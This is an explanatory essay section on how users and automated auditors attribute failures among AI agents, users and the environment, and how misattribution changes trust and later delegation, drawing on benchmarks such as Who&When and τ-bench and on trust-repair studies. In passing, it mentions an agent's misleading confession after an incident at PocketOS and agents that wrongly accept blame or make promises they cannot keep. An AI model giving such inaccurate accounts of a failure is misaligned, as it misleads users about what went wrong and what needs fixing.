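The auditor mostly repeated what the agents had suggested. When no agent had suggested the right link, it did far worse than a random guess among the five links (20%). When the suggestions were removed from the same reports, it found the right link almost half of the time. More capable auditors made the same mistake. In a smaller test on cases where no agent had suggested the right link, GPT-5 was right 5.0% of the time with the suggestions and 28.1% without them.

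Removing the suggestions makes the auditor less accurate when the suggestions are right. The figures in the table imply that removing them would improve overall accuracy only if the agents miss the true origin in more than about 26% of cases. In a second simulation, about software delivery, Arslan found no clear drawback to removing them.

The auditor also gave too much weight to false alarms. In chains without a defect, it never blamed anyone when no agent raised an alarm. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34% of the time if the agent was GPT-4.1 Mini and 63% of the time if it was Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent's account of a failure, like the confession at PocketOS, can mislead its reader in the same way. It seems safer to ask an agent what it observed before asking what went wrong.

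### Faults that are not on the list

Who&When attributes every failure to an agent, never to the instructions or the environment. If the airline's payment page is down, correcting an agent's action won't produce a booking, so the run contains no decisive error under the formal definition. When a web search failed, the benchmark's annotators sometimes had to visit the site to see whether the agent had missed the information or the site didn't have it, but they had to name an agent either way.

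For someone who uses a single agent, "which agent?" has only one possible answer, so a method could score 100% on it while blaming the agent for every failure caused by an outage or a vague request. The step accuracies are more relevant to this user, but they are also based on the assumption that an agent made the decisive mistake.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) establishes whether the agent failed before looking for the earliest decisive failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and the environment before blaming the agent, since a missing permission or an unreliable test can make a correct action look wrong. One way to do this is to rerun the same candidate with only the environment changed and see whether the failure persists. If the log isn't enough to identify the cause, the investigator should leave the fault unassigned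 and record which observation is missing. Who&When gives no credit for leaving the fault unassigned, because every run in it has a culprit.

### Labels for the user, the agent and the environment

τ-bench, a benchmark from the AI company Sierra, comes with a tool that assigns blame among almost the same three candidates that a user with a failed booking would consider. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer who asks an agent for help, for example with an airline booking. The agent must use the right tools and follow the policy of the company it represents. According to Sierra's *tau bench*, finding errors in these conversations by hand is slow and difficult, so Sierra released a program that uses a language model to find them.

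For each failed conversation, the program first assigns the fault to the user, the agent or the environment. It then chooses a type of fault: achieving only part of the goal, using the wrong tool, giving a tool the wrong input or taking an unintended action. It adds a written description to each label. Sierra warns that the labels may be inaccurate because a language model produces them.

There seem to be no published results from the program, including on how it divides failures among the three candidates or how often people agree with its labels. The program shows that a three-way label is practical, but not that a language model can assign one reliably.

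Three labels may also be too few to cover errors in the benchmark itself. According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page that ranks agents on the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. An agent can do the right thing on one of these tasks and still be marked as failing. An ambiguous description could count as a fault in the instructions, but a wrong answer key doesn't fit any of the three labels.

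Simulated customers make mistakes too. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, which introduces a later version called τ²-bench, acknowledges that these customers are unreliable in many benchmarks, which makes it hard to separate the agent's mistakes from theirs. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, uses τ²-bench labels that record the two kinds of error separately. A serious customer error can hinder the agent, as when the customer gives it false information, or help it succeed when it shouldn't have. A minor error doesn't affect the outcome.

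These labels come closer to separating bad instructions from bad work, but they don't show which causes more failures. The judge assesses the customer and the agent by different rules, and checks every fact the customer supplies, so their error rates aren't comparable. The scheme also has no separate label for the environment.

A judge can identify a simulated customer's mistakes only because the customer has a script. If the script gives one date and the customer asks for another, the judge can see that the customer was wrong. A real user has no script. The full log of a failed booking would show that the user wrote "Friday", what the agent searched for and what the airline's site returned, but not which Friday the user meant.

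## How a wrong attribution changes the next delegation

A user who can't tell why a booking failed still has to decide how to handle the next one. Most people change whatever they think went wrong. If they are mistaken, they may replace an agent that works, keep one that doesn't, or leave the real fault unfixed.

### Changing the wrong decision in a naval game

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people changed their decisions after losing a round of a game with two AI advisers. The 26 participants, all video game players, each commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft against a computer-controlled enemy. One adviser suggested how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other suggested how many should attack the enemy's. The player made the final choice once a minute for up to seven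 minutes, so a round's score reflected many decisions about both attack and defence.

Both advisers gave imperfect advice. The defence adviser favoured sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored better when they sent them later and a few at a time. The attack adviser favoured attacking early, which had less effect on the score. A player who had followed both and lost would therefore have gained most by overruling the defence adviser.

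Over six rounds, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad round, while keeping the same approach to defence. After a good round, they were more likely to keep their timing. This interaction between timing and outcome was statistically significant (χ²(1) = 9.18, p = 0.002). It remained significant when Parakh and Feigh included players who had also adjusted their defence within a middle range (χ²(1) = 8.01, p = 0.005).

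Parakh and Feigh infer from behaviour that the players misjudged which decisions had lost them the round. They suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and so held aircraft back. But a player who did this may have been right to suspect their defence and then chosen a poor remedy, since the same five aircraft also had to attack. After each round, the researchers asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had made a completely wrong suggestion. They haven't yet analysed those answers, which could show whom the players blamed.

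The rounds also differed in difficulty, so a bad score could partly reflect a stronger enemy. The two advisers kept the same names throughout, but they were fully trained in the medium and hard rounds and poorly trained in the easy ones. A player who used one round to decide which adviser to trust in the next might then have been relying on a different system, as can happen when a provider replaces the model behind an agent.

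The sample was small, with 26 players and at most 130 transitions between rounds, and the main test used only the transitions in which the approach to defence stayed the same. The test also compares numbers of changes, apparently without adjusting for how many players had attacked early. If early attackers lost more often, that could account for part of the result. The defence treated as best was the one that scored highest in these games, so a better one may have existed.

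The players saw every suggestion from their advisers and made every decision themselves, so they had more information than a user whose agent reports only "booking not completed". If the players still corrected the wrong decision, a user who saw none of the steps would probably do no better.

### How far a failure should lower trust

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004) argue in *Trust Dynamics* that success doesn't always raise trust and failure doesn't always lower it, because people first need to interpret the outcome by attributing it to a cause. On this view, a failure should lower trust in an agent only to the extent that the agent caused it. A success may also deserve little credit, for example if the agent guessed correctly which Friday the user meant.

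In an earlier paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, divide the chance of success into separate beliefs. For a delegated task, their formula amounts to

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × performance.

Opportunity is how strongly the user believes that circumstances will allow the task to succeed. Ability is how strongly they believe that the agent can do the task, and performance is how strongly they believe that it will. The formula treats these beliefs as independent.

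The division matters because the same overall chance of success can call for different remedies. If the user doubts the circumstances, the remedy is to remove obstacles or add safeguards, but if the user doubts the agent, it is to improve or replace the agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that users need to trust an agent less when the environment is safer. For example, a user can accept more mistakes from an agent that is allowed to fill in a booking but not pay for it.

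An invented example shows how attribution can decide whether the user delegates again. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate, represents the user's belief in the agent's reliability. The belief starts at Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80. Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure the user blames on the agent adds one to the second. The user doesn't count failures they blame on other causes, since a failure caused by a broken payment page, for example, isn't evidence about the agent's reliability.

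Suppose the user delegates only if the mean is at least 0.75. This threshold would make sense if a successful booking saved 10 minutes and a failed one wasted 30. The agent then does ten tasks and fails five.

| Failures blamed on the agent | New belief | Mean | Delegate again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Beta(13, 7) | 0.65 | No |
| 3 | Beta(13, 5) | 0.72 | No |
| 2 | Beta(13, 4) | 0.76 | Yes |
| 1 | Beta(13, 3) | 0.81 | Yes |
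| 0 | Beta(13, 2) | 0.87 | Yes |

The agent's record is the same in every row, but the decision depends on how many failures the user blames on the agent. If the agent caused two failures, wrongly blaming it for a third is enough to change the decision. A user who can't tell which failures the agent caused could weight each one by the probability that the agent was at fault. At the 40% probability from the first flight example, the five failures would count as about two, which is just few enough to keep delegating.

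These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out part of the theory of Castelfranchi and Falcone, who oppose reducing trust to a single number. For instance, their theory allows for a limit on acceptable damage that applies however unlikely the damage is. The owner of a company like PocketOS might refuse to let any agent, even one that had never made a mistake, access the production database.

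### Replacing the agent or repairing the cause

The Beta example covers only the user's trust in the agent, but the next task's success also depends on the circumstances. Suppose all five failures had the same cause. Either the payment page was responsible and will keep breaking half of all bookings, or the agent was responsible and the page works. The user can switch to a new agent with an expected reliability of 0.80, switch to a different payment page that always works, or do both.

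| What the user does next | Chance of success if the page was at fault | Chance of success if the agent was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 43% | 65% |
| Changes the agent | 40% | 80% |
| Changes the payment page | 87% | 65% |
| Changes both | 80% | 80% |

If the page was at fault, a user who blames the agent and replaces it does slightly worse than if they had changed nothing, because they have dropped a sound agent and its replacement will fail most of the time on the same page. If the agent was at fault, a user who blames the page keeps a faulty agent and succeeds 65% of the time instead of 80%.

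The next booking can also fail when the user correctly clears the agent. If they decide that the page was to blame but do nothing about it, that booking has only a 43% chance of succeeding. After a few more failures, they may start to doubt an agent they were right to trust.

Changing both gives the user an 80% chance whichever was at fault, so it's a good choice for someone who can switch easily but can't tell which it was. But the user may give up a better agent, and won't learn which change helped.

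Users can discover the mistake of keeping a faulty agent more easily than the mistake of dropping a sound one. A faulty agent keeps failing, which gives the user more chances to reconsider, but a dropped agent gets no more tasks, so it can't correct the user's opinion. Misattribution is especially harmful early on. One failure blamed on the agent lowers the mean of a Beta(8, 2) belief from 0.80 to 0.73, which is below the threshold. With ten times as much experience, Beta(80, 20), the same failure lowers the mean only to 0.79.

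Besides keeping or dropping an agent, users can change how tightly they specify its tasks and how much they check its work, and Castelfranchi and Falcone describe how too little or too much trust distorts such choices. People with too little trust check too much, wait for more proof than the decision needs, and specify a task so tightly that whoever does it can't use their own judgment. People with too much trust check too little, leave the other party choices it can't handle, and are slow to repair the damage.

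Trust can also affect how well the next task goes. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that relying on someone can make them more or less trustworthy, so trust can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Distrust of an agent could also be self-fulfilling. If the user wrongly blames the agent for an outage and adds a price cap that rules out every fare, the agent will fail again, apparently confirming the user's distrust.

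### What people do with a stated cause

Users often learn the supposed cause of a failure from the agent or its provider. Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, propose that Weiner's three properties of a cause (location, stability and controllability) explain when someone's trustworthiness needs repair after a bad outcome and how that person can repair it. Applied to agents, the theory implies that an airline outage should leave an agent's trustworthiness largely intact, but a lasting inability to read the airline's calendar should damage it.

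Experiments show that failures can sharply lower trust, but they offer less evidence on whether the cause of the failure matters. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot delivered materials, first successfully and then with a scripted failure. Ratings of how well it met the task's needs fell from 86 to 41. After the failure, its competence ratings were in the low 50s and its warmth ratings in the mid-60s. The robot then tried to repair trust with facial and audio expressions, but its competence ratings recovered only to the low 60s. The experiment didn't compare causes, so it can't show how much of the fall a better explanation would have prevented.

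*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) compared failures of attention, perception, understanding and response, which it divided into 12 more specific sources. Attention failures include missing the words that should activate the assistant. After these failures, people rated their trust in the assistant's ability at 49.9 out of 100, in its benevolence at 56.0 and in its integrity at 67.7. So people can doubt an assistant's competence while still thinking fairly well of its honesty. But the categories mostly distinguish between things the assistant did wrong, and they don't include a case where it wasn't at fault at all, such as an outage at another company.

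Some robot experiments come closer to testing this by varying whether the robot accepts the fault. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews this research and reports that apologies in which the robot accepted the fault could restore trust better than denials. In some conditions, a denial was worse than not trying to repair trust at all. Logic failures often damaged trust more than other kinds, but accepting the fault worked fairly well across the types of failure tested.

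People trust a robot less when it denies fault, even though the denial implies an outside cause. This seems to conflict with the view that an outside cause should protect trust. But people may simply disbelieve the denial and also judge the robot dishonest, so the result doesn't show that they would punish an agent for an outage they could confirm themselves.

If the user can't confirm the cause, an agent that truthfully reports a broken payment page could lose their trust because it seems to be making excuses. An agent that takes the blame for the failure could keep their trust but mislead them about what needs fixing. An agent could avoid some of these problems by showing the user the error message it received, which gives them something to check.

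*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise lowers trust more sharply than a failure after simpler attempts at repair. An agent that promises "this won't happen again" after an airline's site goes down is promising something it can't control. If the site goes down again the following week, the user has a new reason to distrust the agent, even though it caused neither failure.

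Higher ratings of trust don't guarantee that the user will delegate again. In an experiment with human and robot teammates, people's beliefs about a teammate could recover after a mistake more fully than their willingness to rely on it. Some of the graduate students who used language models, on the other hand, kept using tools they distrusted. For delegation, whether the user hands over the next task and how much authority they give the agent matter more than how they rate it. The experienced agent users only reported that they were more willing to delegate again, and nobody observed their next task.

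### Biased attribution and changing partners

*What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024) examines a decision much like replacing an agent. A University of Portsmouth summary, *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), describes an experiment with 426 students. Each took a computerised quiz and was then paired with either another quiz-taker or a "virtual robot". The students received feedback on the team's performance and judged their own performance and their partner's. Later, they could swap their partner for a randomly chosen one before judging again.

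The feedback covered the whole team, so a bad result could mean that the student, the partner, or both had done badly. Students with a human partner gave more weight to good feedback than to bad when judging themselves and their partner. They became overconfident in their own performance and more hesitant to change partners, even when a new one might have been better.

Students in this experiment could keep a flattering view of themselves by thinking well of their partner too, and their bias didn't lead them to scapegoat the partner. An agent's user with the same bias would err by keeping a faulty agent rather than by dropping a sound one. King's College London's *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* reports the researchers' advice that organisations should reshuffle teams from time to time so that people learn their real strengths. An agent's user could likewise give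 a task to a second agent now and then, even when they see no reason to replace the first.

The economic model in *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021) predicts nearly the opposite. Overconfident people blame outside factors too much for their failures, so they become dissatisfied with their surroundings too easily and try new ones. Underconfident people may stay in poor surroundings and keep doing worse than they could elsewhere. If we count the agent as part of the user's surroundings, an overconfident user would change agents too often, while an underconfident one would keep rewriting prompts for an agent that can't do the job. The developer who believed that ChatGPT was always right would be at risk of making the second mistake.

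In the model, overconfident people blame their surroundings for failure, but the students in the experiment gave too little weight to bad news about both themselves and their partner. So whether users switch too often or too seldom depends on what they conclude about the agent as well as how generously they judge themselves.

With the virtual robot, students gave similar weight to good and bad feedback, and their beliefs about their own performance were more accurate. Murad suggests that overconfidence may be less of a problem when employees work with a robot or an AI tool. If so, users might be better at deciding when to replace an agent than when to replace a colleague.

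But the virtual robot may not have been much like an AI agent. Coutts and colleagues describe a follow-up experiment in which "a random fundamental" replaced the teammate, and people revised their beliefs without bias. If this is the condition that the university calls a robot, the students were judging a randomly determined value rather than software that did the quiz. A further experiment found more distortion when outcomes came from human actions. An agent that writes sentences and chooses how to do its task is between a random number and a person, and these experiments don't show which one users would treat it like.

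Losing may also make people more selective about their partners. In another experiment, 70 people at a large company's office played a game with two robots, one that always cooperated and one that always acted selfishly. The researchers controlled whether the team won or lost. When the team lost, but not when it won, the robots' behaviour significantly affected how competent people thought they were, how much credit or blame they received, and which one people wanted as a future partner. The players could see how each robot behaved, so their preference may have been sensible. If users likewise compare agents mostly after a failure, they could fail to notice that an agent is poor for as long as the bookings happen to succeed.

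### When distrust spreads to other agents

A failure by one agent can also change how much a user trusts others. Some spread is reasonable, because the cause may affect every agent. In the first flight example, the chance that a second agent also fails is the sum of two cases, one where both agents face the same cause and one where only the first agent was at fault:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62.

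The user should expect the second agent to fail on this booking, even though they have learned nothing about its ability. They would be wrong to conclude that the agent can't book a hotel either, unless the same fault would affect the hotel booking. Replacing the agent without fixing the cause makes this mistake more likely. Someone who tries three agents on a broken payment page could easily decide that no agent can make bookings.

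*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that distrust can spread, although AI models did the judging. Six models played a series of games in teams and could check their teammates' work, so less checking indicated more trust. In one version, a teammate was reliable for three games and then failed twice. The more capable models reduced their checking during the reliable games and increased it after the failures.

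GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro concentrated their checks more on the teammate that had failed, while Claude Opus and Sonnet checked the whole team again. Checking everyone takes more effort and directs suspicion at teammates that did nothing wrong, but it would be prudent if the failure might have had a shared cause. Two smaller models had little trust to withdraw, because they had formed little before the failure.

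A failure in the first game had a different effect because no trust had formed yet. Even after the teammate became reliable, some models checked it more than they would have checked one that had never failed, though less than a stranger. This resembles the Beta example, in which a single failure matters more when the user has little experience with the agent.

People may not respond as these models did. After a loss, the naval players changed one part of their strategy more readily than the other, which looks more like blaming one adviser than distrusting both. But they had only two advisers, with clearly separate jobs. When several agents share a task and the user sees only a failed result, the user will find it harder to single one out, and a user who can't may do the next task without any of them.
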